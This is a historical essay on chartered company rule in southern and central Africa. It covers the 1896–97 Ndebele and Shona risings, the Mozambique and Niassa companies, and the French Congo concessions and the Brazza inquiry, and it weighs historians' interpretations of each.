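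The Colonial Office made the company's decision to attack easier by refusing to help. Ministers expected the refusal to discourage an attack, but Rhodes did not want their help, because it would have given them a say in what happened afterwards. One junior official, Sydney Olivier, suggested that the company buy Lobengula's right to raid, as it had bought mining and land rights. His superiors treated this as a clever young man's impractical idea.

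The war cost the company £66,000 in direct expenses, about a third of what it would have cost to keep its police at their 1890 strength for a year. Most of the money came from Gold Fields, Rhodes and Beit.

### Dividing Matabeleland

At first the Colonial Office intended to keep Lobengula on his throne under British control, and Ripon told Loch to handle all the negotiations. Rhodes protested, newspapers under his influence attacked the government, and on 4 November the Cabinet gave way despite Ripon's objections. *The Imperialism of Cecil John Rhodes* (Massie, 2016) quotes the Manchester Guardian calling Rhodes a "machine-gun politician" that month. An Order in Council of July 1894 put Matabeleland and Mashonaland under a single company administration.

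Jameson had already begun handing out farms and marking out towns. The company also seized large numbers of cattle, arguing that they had belonged to Lobengula and were now its property by right of conquest. Loch approved, and thought that losing the cattle would show the Ndebele that they were beaten. Ripon objected that in one sense all Ndebele cattle belonged to the king, so the company could use this argument to leave his people with none. Ripon's intervention probably saved some of the herds, but it did not stop the seizures.

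The government also insisted on a commission to set aside land for Africans. The commission marked out two reserves, Gwaai and Shangani, in dry country north of Bulawayo where few Ndebele had lived. Many Ndebele stayed on their old land, which now belonged to white owners who could demand rent or labour from them.

The best land in both provinces had gone to speculators as well as soldiers. William Milton, whom the directors sent out in 1896 to reorganise the administration, told his wife that Jameson had given "nearly the whole country" to Willoughby and others like him. Milton wrote that the government had no valuable land left for new settlers.

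## The Ndebele and Shona risings of 1896–97

The Ndebele rose against the British South Africa Company in March 1896, less than two and a half years after it had taken Bulawayo. Many Shona chiefs followed in June. Their rising baffled the company, which had claimed in 1893 that it was fighting Lobengula to save the Shona from Ndebele raids. According to Hansard, putting down the risings cost the company £2,250,000, about 34 times its direct spending on the war of 1893.

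### Cattle, labour and tax

In April 1896 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, sent Sir Richard Martin to report on the company's government. John Ellis, a Liberal MP, read Martin's conclusions to the Commons two years later. Martin blamed the Ndebele rising on the company's labour and cattle rules, on the cattle disease rinderpest, and on the company's failure to subdue the Ndebele thoroughly in 1893.

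The Ndebele had probably owned at least 200,000 cattle before the 1893 war. In 1895 a commission counted about 74,000. It assigned 41,000 to Ndebele owners and 33,000 to the company, which left its share with the Ndebele and collected it gradually. Each native commissioner, the official in charge of an African district, had to send in 50 animals a month. Martin called the company's original claim to all the cattle a "fatal mistake" and said the repeated collections had spread distrust.

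Rinderpest arrived in February 1896. The company's veterinary officers tried to stop it by shooting every infected herd, including thousands of healthy animals. Some Ndebele concluded that the whites had given cattle back only to kill them out of spite. Drought and locusts made food scarce as well.

The native commissioners also supplied workers to the government, the mines and private employers. They asked the indunas for men first and took them by force if that failed. Eight of the fifteen commissioners admitted this to Martin. African police, many of them young men who now gave orders to their elders, rounded up the workers. Martin wrote that everyone acknowledged the cruelty and extortion of these police. Albert Grey, now Earl Grey and the company's administrator in Rhodesia, conceded that some white employers had found excuses not to pay their workers.

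In Mashonaland, the chief native commissioner, J. S. Brabant, collected the hut tax in 1895 by flogging people, burning villages and taking livestock. One British journalist heard that the Shona had preferred Ndebele rule because the Ndebele troubled them only once a year.

George Wyndham, a Conservative MP and an admirer of Rhodes, objected that the fighting had confined Martin largely to Bulawayo while he was writing. This is a fair reason to doubt some details, but it does not account for the commissioners' own admissions. Horn (1986), in *“Chimurenga” 1896–1897*, goes further and argues that European pressure on Africans before the risings was minimal. White settlement was thin. Ellis told the Commons that Europeans had claimed 1,070 farms but occupied only 150, with 900 acres under cultivation. But the company could take cattle, taxes and workers from places where no settler lived, so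 the small number of occupied farms is a poor measure of the pressure.

### The raid on the Transvaal

At the end of December 1895, Jameson led several hundred men, most of them company police, into the Transvaal. Rhodes had planned the invasion to support a rising by foreigners in Johannesburg against the Boer government. The rising failed, and the Boers captured Jameson's force within days. Matabeleland had lost most of its police, and the Ndebele attacked less than three months later.

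The Jameson Raid cost Rhodes the premiership of the Cape and his seat on the company's board. Jameson and several officers went to prison in Britain, but nobody prosecuted Rhodes. A parliamentary committee condemned him in 1897, but Chamberlain then told the Commons that nothing had affected Rhodes's "personal position as a man of honour". Massie argues that Rhodes's allies in Britain contained the damage so well that many people came to see a humiliating failure as a selfless act of patriotism.

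### The war around Bulawayo

In March and April 1896 the Ndebele killed about 150 settlers, and most of the other whites in Matabeleland took refuge in fortified camps at Bulawayo and three smaller places. The company's annual report later listed 390 people killed and 150 wounded in the two risings, not counting soldiers. Ellis compared these figures with the white population at the last census, which was 5,708. The dead made up nearly 7% of it.

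The Ndebele had changed their tactics since 1893. They shot from cover at patrols leaving Bulawayo rather than charging the Maxim guns. But they left open the road south through Mangwe, which the settlers needed for supplies and reinforcements. According to Horn, the historian Julian Cobbing explains this by the fact that two Ndebele chiefs, Gampu Sithole and Faku Ndweni, had sided with the company.

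Rhodes joined a relief column from Salisbury. Lieutenant-Colonel Herbert Plumer brought the Matabeleland Relief Force from the south, and General Sir Frederick Carrington took command of the imperial troops. Their patrols burned villages and carried off grain. Frederick Selous, a hunter who had guided the Pioneer Column in 1890, wrote that his party fired on Africans on sight and chased those who ran. The fighting probably killed more than 3,000 Ndebele between April and July.

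On 5 July Plumer attacked a stronghold in the hills north-east of Bulawayo with 750 white and 200 black soldiers. About eighteen of his men died. Carrington's forces then attacked the Matopos, a maze of granite hills south of the town, where the Ndebele had good cover and Maxims were much less useful. After two assaults with heavy losses, clearing the hills seemed likely to need a long siege, which the company could hardly afford.

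### Rhodes in the Matopos

Rhodes decided to negotiate. A widow of Mzilikazi, Lobengula's father, carried messages between the two sides, and on 21 August Rhodes went into the hills with three companions to meet the indunas.

One of them, Somabhulana, described how the company had treated the Ndebele. Rhodes asked why they had killed women and children. Somabhulana replied that tax collectors had shot four African women before the rising. The interpreter was Johannes Colenbrander, the company man who had misled Lobengula in 1893. He told Rhodes that this was true and that he should drop the subject if he wanted peace.

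Rhodes promised to end the abuses and restore the indunas' former standing. After three more meetings, the war in Matabeleland ended in October. The company then handed out grain worth £50,000, some of which its own forces had captured. It paid settlers in Matabeleland £250,000 in compensation. The grain did not end the famine, and in April 1897 an official estimated that a quarter of the people of Inyati, a district north of Bulawayo, had starved to death.

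The talks also helped Rhodes restore his reputation after the Jameson Raid. According to Massie, Rhodes and his associates used the Ndebele rising to present him to the British public as an indispensable imperial hero again. Wyndham, who visited in October 1896, told the Commons that he had watched the indunas sit with Rhodes evening after evening, seven weeks after fighting him. Rhodes showed courage in meeting the indunas, and the peace saved lives. But he had been with the troops since the spring and offered talks only when victory had become too expensive.

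### Dynamite in Mashonaland

The Shona rising began in mid-June in the districts south-west of Salisbury and killed about 120 whites within days. The company had sent many of its men to fight in Matabeleland. British mounted infantry under Lieutenant-Colonel Edwin Alderson arrived at the end of July.

The Shona lived in many small chiefdoms and often took refuge in caves. Troops burned the villages, removed the grain and then dropped dynamite into the caves. In October a patrol trapped Chief Manyepera's people near Marandellas. Sixty women and children came out after the first explosions. The soldiers then set off several cases of dynamite, and only two of those still inside survived.

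Rhodes never negotiated with the Shona chiefs as he had with the Ndebele in the Matopos. On his way to Salisbury that autumn he joined an attack on a chief's village, and he wrote to Grey that they had destroyed it, "killing a good many natives". Makoni, a powerful chief in the east, offered to surrender if his life was spared. Rhodes and the company's officials were inclined to agree, but the imperial authorities demanded unconditional surrender. Troops dynamited Makoni's caves, captured him, and shot him in public after a hasty court martial, which left other chiefs with little reason to surrender.

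Alderson's men left at the end of 1896, partly because keeping them was expensive. The company's police and volunteers went on attacking strongholds and destroying crops until the following autumn. Estimates of the number of Africans killed in the two risings usually range from 5,000 to 10,000, and famine may have killed a similar number.

People in Britain still debate how far Rhodes was to blame for the violence. In *Cecil Rhodes*, Beinart (2022) examines the violence in Zimbabwe because it became a central issue after Oxford students demanded the removal of a statue of Rhodes. In *A critical response*, the ethicist Nigel Biggar (2022) disputes an earlier account that Beinart wrote for Oriel College, which owns the statue. Biggar accepts part of the charge that Rhodes was directly responsible for violence and conquest, but finds most of it misleading. Rhodes's letter to Grey makes it hard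 to clear him of blame for the violence in Mashonaland.

### Who organised the risings?

The company's officials believed that priests had secretly planned both risings. In a 1967 book, the historian Terence Ranger agreed that religious leaders had been in charge, but he saw them as forerunners of African nationalism.

Ranger's theory, which Horn summarises in detail, rested on two religious institutions. Priests of the high god Mwari kept shrines in the Matopos and other hills. Farther north, mediums spoke for *mhondoro*, the spirits of dead rulers and other powerful ancestors. Ranger thought Mwari's priests united the Ndebele with their former subjects in March, and that one of them, Mkwati, then sent agents to Mashayamombe, a chief in the Hartley district south-west of Salisbury. There, in Ranger's account, the medium of the spirit Kaguvi invited men from the central Shona chiefdoms to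 plan a simultaneous attack, which messengers and signal fires set off in June.

Cobbing attacked the first half of this account in the 1970s. He argued that the Ndebele state had survived the defeat of 1893 much better than anyone had supposed. The indunas still led their districts, and many of the rebels supported Lobengula's son Nyamanda as the next king, so the Ndebele had their own leaders and did not need priests to organise them. The Mwari cult was also in no state to run a war, because the Ndebele had killed one of its important priests and two more were in the Transvaal. Cobbing traced the story of a priestly conspiracy to the first panicky telegrams from Bulawayo, from which it passed into the company's reports and then into Ranger's book. In his view, the Shona rose in June because they had similar grievances and could see that the whites were in trouble.

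David Beach, who knew the Shona evidence best, used many of the same documents as Ranger in *‘Chimurenga’* (1979) and found that Ranger had misread some and misquoted others. For example, an official at Hartley had reported that Mashayamombe's people had planned to attack the local police and traders but had given up the idea. Ranger's book mentioned the plan but not that they had abandoned it.

Beach argued that the Shona leaders who contacted Mkwati were looking for medicine against locusts. They came back with news that the Ndebele were beating the whites. Mashayamombe's area went to war, and the rising spread in a "ripple effect", with each community deciding what to do when it heard the news. Zhanta, who carried the order to fight to a chiefdom east of Salisbury, said he had set out to get locust medicine.

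Much of this evidence comes from murder trials, and men who might hang had good reason to deny any planning. But witnesses who were not on trial also described killings that began within a day or so of the news, and none mentioned a prior plan. Beach's account also better explains why some chiefs stayed out. He writes in *The Politics of Collaboration* that every chief whose country Europeans had penetrated had to decide whether to rise. He found the pressure just as heavy where chiefs stayed loyal to the company, and some of these chiefs, such as Chirumanzu, fought on its side. Their choices often depended on old rivalries. Cobbing estimated that only about 30% of the Shona rose.

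In a new preface in 1978, Ranger admitted that his picture of the African past now looked oversimplified. His theory of a centrally planned rising has not recovered from these criticisms, although religious leaders did matter in some places. Gumboreshumba, the medium of Kaguvi, sent out messages urging people to fight. Beach thinks that officials exaggerated his importance because their base at Salisbury lay between the two areas where he was influential. According to Bhila, in *The 1896-97 Southern Rhodesian War Reconsidered*, Beach found that the major mediums influenced much smaller areas than Ranger believed.

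Nehanda, a female spirit, became the most famous figure of the rising, but even Ranger gave her medium, Charwe, a smaller role than he gave Kaguvi's medium. The authorities hanged both mediums in Salisbury. Beach later questioned whether Charwe was guilty of the murder for which she was hanged.

### The controls of 1898

By 1897 members of both houses of Parliament wanted more control over the company. According to Hansard, one peer asked in July for an assurance that the imperial government would supervise the company's administration. Chamberlain's scheme of 1898 put the company's police and soldiers under a British officer. It also created a resident commissioner, whom the Crown would appoint and pay. He would sit on the company's council in Rhodesia and report to the high commissioner in South Africa, who could veto laws and official appointments. White voters would elect four members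 of the council, but the company would still choose the majority.

Sir Robert Reid, another Liberal MP, thought this gave Africans little protection. The resident commissioner could speak in council but not vote. He could not overrule the administrator or deal directly with junior officials, and he had to request all his information through the administrator. Reid wanted an official to whom anyone could complain and who could stop an abuse on the spot. He said the company had already been breaking the law, because an 1894 order forbade it to restrict Africans in ways that did not apply equally to Europeans. Chamberlain's new rules for governing Africans were still going back and forth between London and Cape Town when the Commons debated the scheme in May 1898.

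The change in control of the armed forces was the most useful, because it made another private invasion of the Transvaal much harder. But Rhodes had returned to the board, and Chamberlain said he saw no reason to interfere with the shareholders' choice. Yet the Duke of Abercorn, the company's chairman, had told Parliament that Rhodes used to hold a power of attorney to do "precisely what he likes".

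The company kept its charter mainly because the government did not want to pay for Rhodesia. By March 1897 the company had run up deficits of £1,145,000, excluding the cost of the war, yet it could still find investors. Wyndham told the Commons that the public had recently paid in £1,250,000 when the company offered 250,000 new shares at £2 each. He asked whether a Crown colony would have received the £6 million the company had spent, or a guarantee of interest on £3,150,000 of railway investment. He added that even Rhodes's opponents in Cape Town did not want Britain to withdraw the charter. They disliked the idea of a Crown colony and expected the settlers to govern themselves before long.

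Rhodes had told shareholders that the inhabitants of Rhodesia would one day take on the £6 million as a public debt and repay the company. Reid pointed out that there were only about 10,000 settlers to repay it, and predicted that "John Bull" would end up paying.

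## Companies in Mozambique and the French Congo

Portugal could not afford to govern Mozambique, whereas Britain could have paid to govern Rhodesia but preferred to leave the expense to Rhodes's shareholders. The Portuguese government was close to bankruptcy and could borrow little in Europe, and few Portuguese had money to invest overseas. In 1891 the government handed the centre and north of the colony to two companies, hoping they would bring in capital and keep the British out.

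Vail (1976), in *Mozambique's Chartered Companies*, calls the result "the rule of the feeble". He argues that foreigners easily bought control of both companies, and that the areas the companies governed ended up the poorest in the colony. Lisbon's archives for the period were still closed, so Vail relied mainly on reports by British consuls and diplomats. These officials were seldom generous to the Portuguese, but their harshest reports concern a company that British investors controlled and British ministers protected.

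### A rival for Rhodes

In the 1870s the Portuguese held little of Mozambique beyond the lower Zambezi valley and some coastal settlements. The Portuguese colonel Paiva d'Andrada obtained a gold concession on the Zambezi in 1878 and founded several companies, which all ran short of money because investors avoided places that Portugal did not control. In 1888 he combined his interests south of the Zambezi in the Mozambique Company. Rhodes's British South Africa Company also wanted the gold in the Manica district, and in late 1890 its officials arrested d'Andrada.

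Portugal responded in February 1891 with a new charter that gave the Mozambique Company full sovereign rights over Manica and Sofala. This territory ran from the Zambezi estates in the north to the Sabi River in the south and included the port of Beira. In return, the company had to build railways, roads, schools and hospitals and settle Portuguese families.

The government tried to keep the company Portuguese by requiring that its headquarters be in Lisbon and that most of its directors be Portuguese citizens living in Portugal. But anyone could buy shares, and the company could grant its own concessions to foreigners. British investors soon had about 40% of the shares, and French investors held many of the others. At the end of 1891 the British minister in Lisbon reported that the company had become virtually British.

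Albert Ochs, a British diamond merchant whom Rhodes had kept off the British South Africa Company's board, came to dominate the Mozambique Company. He hired English-speaking officials. In 1896 a Portuguese colonial officer complained that the company posted its orders in English and that people in Beira ignored Portuguese holidays.

### Who profited from Beira

Beira mattered because it was the natural port for Rhodesia. The Mozambique Company gave a nominee of Rhodes the right to build a railway from there to Mashonaland, so the most valuable line in the territory went to the people Portugal had wanted to keep out. The railway workers, who were mostly British and well armed, flew the Union Jack and issued their own stamps. When Rhodes passed through in 1896, a railway official warned the Portuguese governor that the men would seize Beira if he tried to arrest Rhodes.

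The territory's most important trade was in goods passing through to the interior, but this traffic fell into a long depression after 1900. South African Railways gained control of the Beira line and raised its rates to push freight onto the routes to the Cape. The company had little other trade to rely on. In 1907 its territory exported only £117,414 worth of local produce.

The directors made their money from the shares instead. In 1897 they declared a dividend of 7.5%, apparently to raise the share price, and the next year they sold new £1 shares for £2 5s. A Paris bank took 108,000 of them, which at that price would have brought in £243,000. The directors deposited the proceeds in European banks rather than risk them in Africa. In 1907 the company announced large gold discoveries in Manica. The reports were false, but the share price rose and Ochs made a substantial profit. Rhodes's company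 had also sold shares on the prospect of gold, but it had spent heavily in Rhodesia.

British ministers treated the ownership of the company's shares as a matter of foreign policy. French financiers had taken control in 1897, and in 1902 Sir George Goldie, who no longer had a chartered company of his own, suggested that Britain intervene. The Foreign Office spent three years pressing Portugal to help Ochs's faction regain control. By 1909 French investors were back in charge and paying themselves dividends that the company had not earned. Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, later asked the high commissioner in South Africa to find a rich South African to buy shares. This helped Libert Oury, a British director who wanted to cooperate with Rhodes's old company, take over.

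Oury saw that he could profit from Beira without governing anything. In the 1920s he obtained the right to develop the port for a separate British company, in which the British South Africa Company also had an interest. A Foreign Office official noted that he had contrived to have "all the Lisbon politicians in his pay". Vail concludes that the Mozambique Company was never a financial success, but that the businesses it had granted concessions to were. They used the port and railway, while the Mozambique Company had to pay for the administration.

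### Two hundred policemen

A British colonel toured the Mozambique Company's territory in 1911 and reported a general opinion that fifty determined, well-armed men could easily take it over. The company had about 200 policemen, half of them conscripted convicts, and some 30,000 rounds of ammunition.

Even this force could make villagers work. Forced labour was legal and universal, and the company set the hut tax so high that people had to work for long periods to pay it. It banned recruiters from taking men out of the territory because it wanted the men for local sugar plantations and public works. Women had to grow cotton and other crops and sell them only to the company's agents. Local officials earned little but kept a percentage of the receipts from cotton, beeswax and rubber, so they had a reason to demand more. When money ran short in 1910, the company doubled the hut tax and cut its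 already small spending in the territory.

Many people left for Nyasaland (now Malawi), the neighbouring British protectorate. By 1908 a man caught trying to leave faced twenty months of unpaid forced labour. In 1917 an attempt to recruit 5,000 porters for the war in East Africa set off a serious revolt, the Makombe rising. Afterwards Oury wrote to the governor of Nyasaland, suggesting that he raise the hut tax there from three shillings to £1. The company complained that Africans in its territory worked six months a year while those in Nyasaland worked much less. It evidently hoped that higher taxes in Nyasaland would give people less reason to leave.

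### The Niassa Company's slow conquest

Portugal chartered the Niassa Company in September 1891 to govern the far north of Mozambique, about 80,000 square miles. The charter's term was 25 years, later extended to 35. Bernardo Dauphias, who held the concession, had trouble finding even the £10,000 he needed to bring it into force. Unlike the Mozambique Company's territory, his concession had no port with a rich hinterland to attract investors.

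The company did not try to govern until the end of the 1890s, and in 1898 it collected only £776 in hut tax. In 1906 it was defeated several times by Machemba, a Yao chief who had fought the Germans and then fled from their territory into the company's. At Palma, on the coast, his men and those of local Swahili rulers routed a company force of 400. Another Yao chief, Mataka, stayed independent until 1912, when troops from Nyasaland helped defeat him. The Makonde held out until after the First World War.

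The company controlled too little of the country to stop the slave trade to Arabia, and it decided to profit from the trade by selling gunpowder without restriction. One trading post on the island of Ibo sold 4,000 kegs in 1910. A British vice-consul wrote in 1911 that beyond the military posts "literally nothing whatsoever" suggested that Europeans had ever been there.

### Taxes and migrant workers

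The company's main asset was the labour of the people it could reach. Lewis and Marks, a South African firm, began buying its shares in the 1890s to secure workers for the gold mines of the Rand. In 1903 the company let the mines' recruiting organisation, the Witwatersrand Native Labour Association, operate in its territory. The association took men by force, which provoked risings. Each year, 70 of every thousand recruits died at the Rand.

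South Africa banned recruitment from the region in 1913 because of these deaths. The company's backers had already begun sending men to sugar estates on the lower Zambezi and to port works at Mombasa. They now agreed to supply men to the copper mines of Katanga, in the Belgian Congo. The workers received much of their pay in vouchers they could spend only at Lewis and Marks's shops.

The hut tax brought in £31,430 by 1912, about forty times as much as in 1898. According to the British consular officer, soldiers collected it by rounding up all the women they could catch and holding them until their husbands or fathers paid. Officials kept 4% of what they collected, and some collected the tax more than once a year. They could also run their own plantations. With so many men working abroad, officials forced women and children to work on these plantations, often with great brutality. By 1919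 more than 100,000 people had fled to Nyasaland.

The company gave almost nothing in return. Its charter required a school in every settlement of 500 people or more, but the company never built one. In the mid-1920s it had three doctors for 300,000 people. It kept raising taxes and demanded payment in silver or British banknotes, although it paid its workers in Portuguese paper money that was losing value. By one estimate, people had about sixpence a head left to spend after tax in 1927.

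### A colony that changed hands by share sale

Nobody needed to conquer northern Mozambique or sign a treaty to take it over, because whoever held enough shares controlled its government.

| Date | Who controlled the Niassa Company | How they gained control |
|---|---|---|
| 1891 | Bernardo Dauphias | concession from the Portuguese government |
| 1908 | Lewis and Marks | loans through Nyassa Consolidated, a British holding company |
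| May 1914 | German banks and shipping lines | bought Nyassa Consolidated's shares through intermediaries |
| 1917 | British government | seized the German shares during the war |
| 1918 | Owen Philipps, a British shipowner | bought the shares at four shillings each |

The German government supported the purchase of 1914. Britain did not object, since the two countries had secretly agreed in 1898 how to divide Portugal's colonies, with northern Mozambique going to Germany. After the war began, the South African general Jan Smuts urged the British government to keep control of the shares. He called the territory "a big colony in itself" that Britain could have "very cheaply indeed". Philipps had to promise not to sell the shares without the government's permission.

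Portugal had by then decided to cancel the charter because the company had neglected its duties. Britain, to which Portugal owed large war debts, objected. British officials privately admitted that the company's record recalled "the worst horrors of the Congo". They argued for keeping the charter because publicity about this record might strengthen demands for international control of tropical Africa. Fresh reports of rape and mutilation arrived in 1922, and the Foreign Office warned Philipps to prevent any more "revolting incidents". He replied that reform would be easier if his charter ran for another thirty or forty years.

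This episode and an earlier one support Vail's view that Portugal's weakness kept the companies in power. In 1912 Dr Temudo, the Portuguese government's representative in the territory, tried to campaign against the company's abuses, and powerful people in Lisbon had him dismissed.

### Did company rule leave these areas poorer?

Vail's claim that the companies left their territories the poorest in Mozambique is harder to establish, since the north was already poor. In 1888–89, before the Niassa Company existed, the government's revenue from all of northern Mozambique was just £23,044. Economists have since studied the question with border comparisons like the one Lowes and Montero used for Leopold's rubber concessions.

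*Colonial (Dis)Integration* (Zambrano Roman 2022) combines a 2011 survey of 17,780 people with data on company borders, which largely followed rivers. In later results presented under the same title (Roman 2024), people just inside the old Niassa border have worse health and less education than those just outside it, while people just inside the Mozambique Company's border are healthier and better educated than their neighbors outside.

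*Private Colonialism in Africa* (Chiovelli, Le Rossignol and colleagues, 2023), a study of colonial companies' long-term effects across the continent, suggests a reason for the difference. It found that people today have fewer household possessions and less education where companies used violence and held monopolies, and are better off where companies invested in roads, railways and schools. The Mozambique Company's territory at least got a port and a railway, though others paid most of the cost. The study's findings are correlations, however, and companies may have invested in places that already had better prospects.

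The comparison may also make the Mozambique Company look better than it was. North of the Zambezi, many of its neighbours lived under the Zambezia Company, which had immense economic powers but no sovereign rights. People inside the Mozambique Company's border may therefore be doing better than people whom another company exploited. To the south, the comparison could also pick up the effects of mine work. From 1893 to 1942, a line separated the far south, where men could leave for the Rand's mines, from the rest of the colony, where the authorities restricted recruitment (Denton Schneider 2024).

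Comparison is also difficult because the colony had no normal form of rule to serve as a standard. *Colonial State Formation Without Integration* (2017) argues that Mozambique combined three colonial economies found in separate regions elsewhere in Africa: peasant farming for export, company concessions and reserves of migrant labour. Vail's judgement holds up well for the Niassa Company. Roman's results make it doubtful for the Mozambique Company, although that company's forced labour was still brutal.

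### Forty concessions in the French Congo

France was far richer than Portugal, but its government did not want to spend money on the French Congo, and its large banks preferred to lend to Russia and Turkey. In 1899 the colonial minister turned to Leopold's Congo as a model. Private firms were to make the investments that the state refused to make, according to Coquery-Vidrovitch (2001) in *Le Congo au temps des grandes compagnies concessionnaires 1898-1930. Tome 1*, the standard history of the French companies.

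Forty decrees in 1899 and 1900 divided most of the French Congo among companies. Berenson (2018), in *The Politics of Atrocity*, gives the size of their concessions as 1,200 to 140,000 square kilometres, though nobody knew the country well enough to map them accurately. Each company had the sole right to exploit its area for thirty years and owed the state 15% of its profits.

The companies had a monopoly on the land's rubber and ivory but did not own the land outright. As in Leopold's Congo, villagers could no longer sell these goods to other merchants. Two British firms, John Holt and Hatton & Cookson, had owned about half of the main trading posts in the colony. In 1899 the companies began confiscating Holt's rubber. Holt protested that France had promised free trade in the region at the Berlin Conference, and he found allies among the British humanitarians who were campaigning against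 Leopold.

Investors were enthusiastic at first. Shares in one company, the Société de l'Ibenga, doubled in value between late 1899 and the middle of 1900. But France had copied Leopold's monopolies and had not matched his spending on an army and a railway around the Congo's rapids. The French colony had no railway, so porters had to carry goods overland, and a tiny African police force was responsible for more than a million square miles. By 1904 a quarter of the companies had disappeared, and the rest had lost a combined total of nearly 10 million francs.

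### Paying tax in rubber

The companies had no legal power to tax or punish anyone, but some used force. A retired manager told a Paris newspaper in 1905 that his firm had tied men down and given them fifty lashes with a hippopotamus-hide whip until they brought in ivory and rubber. He said he had often seen the company's armed agents enter villages and take ivory without paying.

The colonial administration also helped the companies obtain rubber. It needed revenue, but few Africans had French money, so officials collected a head tax in goods. Villagers brought rubber to the local official, who passed it to the company's agent, and the company paid the administration in cash. Neither the administration nor the company had to offer a wage that would have persuaded people to gather the rubber. Coquery-Vidrovitch sees the tax in kind as the symbol of a partnership between official and trader.

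Berenson describes a case at Mongoumba, on the Ubangi River, where people were fleeing across the water from the brutality of the colony's guards. To collect the tax before they had all gone, the senior French official in the region had his guards seize 58 women and ten children. The men brought rubber, which he gave to the company's agent. He then decided it was not enough and took the hostages to Bangui, where he locked them in a windowless hut six metres by four. Twenty-five died in the first twelve days. By the time a newly arrived doctor heard their moans and opened the door, only 21 of the 68 were still alive. The court in Brazzaville dismissed the case for lack of evidence, and the administration moved the official to the capital, a more desirable posting.

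Some companies killed on a larger scale. In 1965 a former official named Guibet told Coquery-Vidrovitch that, when he was just out of colonial school, he had uncovered massacres by the Mpoko company near Bangui. The company's local manager had tried to bribe him, and the colonial minister had made him swear to keep quiet. Guibet agreed to tell her what he knew if she could find the facts in the archives. She found traces of 1,500 murders, about half of them certain and the others probable, in files that nobody had consulted before.

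Coquery-Vidrovitch thinks the French system was nevertheless less deadly than Leopold's because its government and companies were less closely integrated. Leopold was both ruler and trader, whereas in the French Congo a conscientious official could obstruct a company or report it. Guibet's case supports her view, but it also shows how little such an official could achieve when his minister sided with the company.

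### The Brazza inquiry

French newspapers began reporting on the colony's violence in February 1905, when a magistrate charged Georges Toqué, a young colonial administrator, with murder. His colleague Fernand Gaud had killed an African prisoner with dynamite in 1903. The killing was real, though the press invented some of the most lurid details. Ministers had known about it for months, and four official inspections since 1893 had documented other abuses in the colony.

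Étienne Clémentel, the colonial minister, quickly announced an inquiry, partly to avoid an international one like the one Leopold had been forced to accept. His first choice to lead it declined. The president of the Republic then publicly proposed Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, the explorer who had founded the colony and governed it until colonial officials helped push him out in 1898. Brazza was a national hero, so Clémentel could hardly refuse him.

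The minister tried to determine the result in advance. He gave Brazza six months, including the journey, and told Émile Gentil, the head of the colony, not to cooperate. He instructed Brazza to confirm that abuses were "extremely rare", to show how French methods differed from Leopold's, and to avoid any "sterile theoretical discussion" of the concession system in the report.

Brazza left Marseille in April. In the north of the colony, villagers performed a dance for his party, which he understood as a message about captives. He questioned the local administrator and found 119 women and children whom officials were holding hostage nearby. He also learned about the deaths at Bangui. Félicien Challaye, a young philosopher who travelled with him, described much of this in the Paris newspaper *Le Temps*.

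Challaye also reported on the trial of Toqué and Gaud in Brazzaville. Toqué testified that his superiors had told him nothing mattered more than finding porters and collecting taxes. When people refused, he had taken their wives and children hostage. He claimed that when he reported shooting a "rebel" without trial, his superior approved and advised him to keep such things to himself. The court sentenced both men to five years in prison, which most white residents of the town considered outrageously harsh.

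Brazza concluded that Gentil should lose his post, but fell ill on the way home and died at Dakar on 14 September. The government gave him a grand public funeral and began suppressing his findings. When someone leaked his notes, Gentil's staff dismissed them as lies and blamed the deaths at Bangui on an enemy tribe. Most newspapers lost interest, and only the socialist *L'Humanité* kept up the attack.

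Clémentel appointed a second commission under Jean-Marie de Lanessan, a former colonial minister, to judge between the two sides. Most of its members favoured Gentil. Their report cleared him and blamed the abuses on a few individuals, but also found that the concessions had been a bad idea and that France should grant no more. The Foreign Ministry feared that even this report would bring criticism from rival powers and lawsuits from the companies. The National Assembly voted to keep the findings of both inquiries secret. The government printed ten copies of Lanessan's report and archived them, and it remained unpublished until 2014.

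Berenson believes that if Brazza had lived, his fame might have forced real reforms. That is plausible for officials like Gentil, but the companies would have been harder to remove because their contracts had more than twenty years to run.

### Companies with nothing to sell

The second volume of Coquery-Vidrovitch's history, *Le Congo au temps des grandes compagnies concessionnaires 1898-1930. Tome 2*, sorts the companies into failures and successes. Some of the failures had almost no presence in Africa. In 1903 the Mobaye company had one employee in its concession. Before he left Europe he was promised that he would find everything he needed, but there were no goods, food or medicine when he arrived. The only instruction he received was to falsify the accounts, and he eventually had to ask the colonial administration for a free passage home.

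A group of companies in Gabon had better connections. Their president, Du Vivier de Streel, had worked in the colonial minister's private office. After ten years only one of the companies reported an overall profit, of 58,000 francs, while the others had lost between a quarter and all of their capital. In 1910 one firm's supplies for the whole year were 1,000 francs' worth of goods, two canoe-loads of cargo and a case of matches. That year the group got new forestry rights from the colony in return for giving up land that it had received only to develop.

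Investors' reasons for keeping such unprofitable businesses going are unclear. Belgians had interests in several, including a group that held 35,000 square kilometres beside the Congo River until 1929 and lost money for almost all of that time. Coquery-Vidrovitch suggests the Belgian investors may have wanted to keep the land idle so that nobody there could compete with Leopold's Congo, but she found no direct evidence of this.

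The Ngoko-Sangha company tried to make its money from compensation. Its concession lay along the border with German Cameroon, and German traders had been buying rubber on the French side. The company's contract ruled out claims for damage caused by insecurity, revolt or war, but the company still demanded 1,359,000 francs in 1902. It later raised the claim to 12,675,000, more than four times its capital. Arbitrators awarded it 2,393,000 francs. The company had nominated one of them, André Tardieu, a future prime minister who wrote about foreign affairs for *Le Temps*.

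The government planned to take the money from the colony's budget to avoid explaining the deal to parliament. A new rule requiring parliament to examine any payment above 100,000 francs exposed the plan, and deputies attacked it in April 1911. The company never got the money. It had hardly traded in much of its territory, where people wore bark cloth because they could no longer buy European goods. One of the few things it had sold in quantity was weapons, including 10,745 guns between 1900 and 1907.

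Coquery-Vidrovitch counts four companies as successes. Two of them eventually moved beyond gathering wild products into early industry or plantations, and a third relied on trade. She describes the business of the fourth, the Sultanates company on the upper Ubangi, as an "economy of pillage".

Forced labour outlasted many of the companies. Roads and motor vehicles reduced the need for porters during the First World War, but in the 1920s the administration conscripted large numbers of men to build a railway, and people again fled or rebelled. In 1927 the novelist André Gide published an account of his travels in the colony, denouncing abuses like those Brazza had found 22 years earlier. The most serious revolts in the colony's history lasted from 1928 to 1932.

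## How company rule ended and who was paid

Many of the French Congo's concession companies failed or merged long before their thirty-year contracts ran out. The companies that governed territory usually gave it up in exchange for money, and none of them returned power to the African rulers who had lost it. Their home governments recovered some of the money from the colonies.

| Old ruler | New ruler | Main payment | What the old ruler kept |
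|---|---|---|---|
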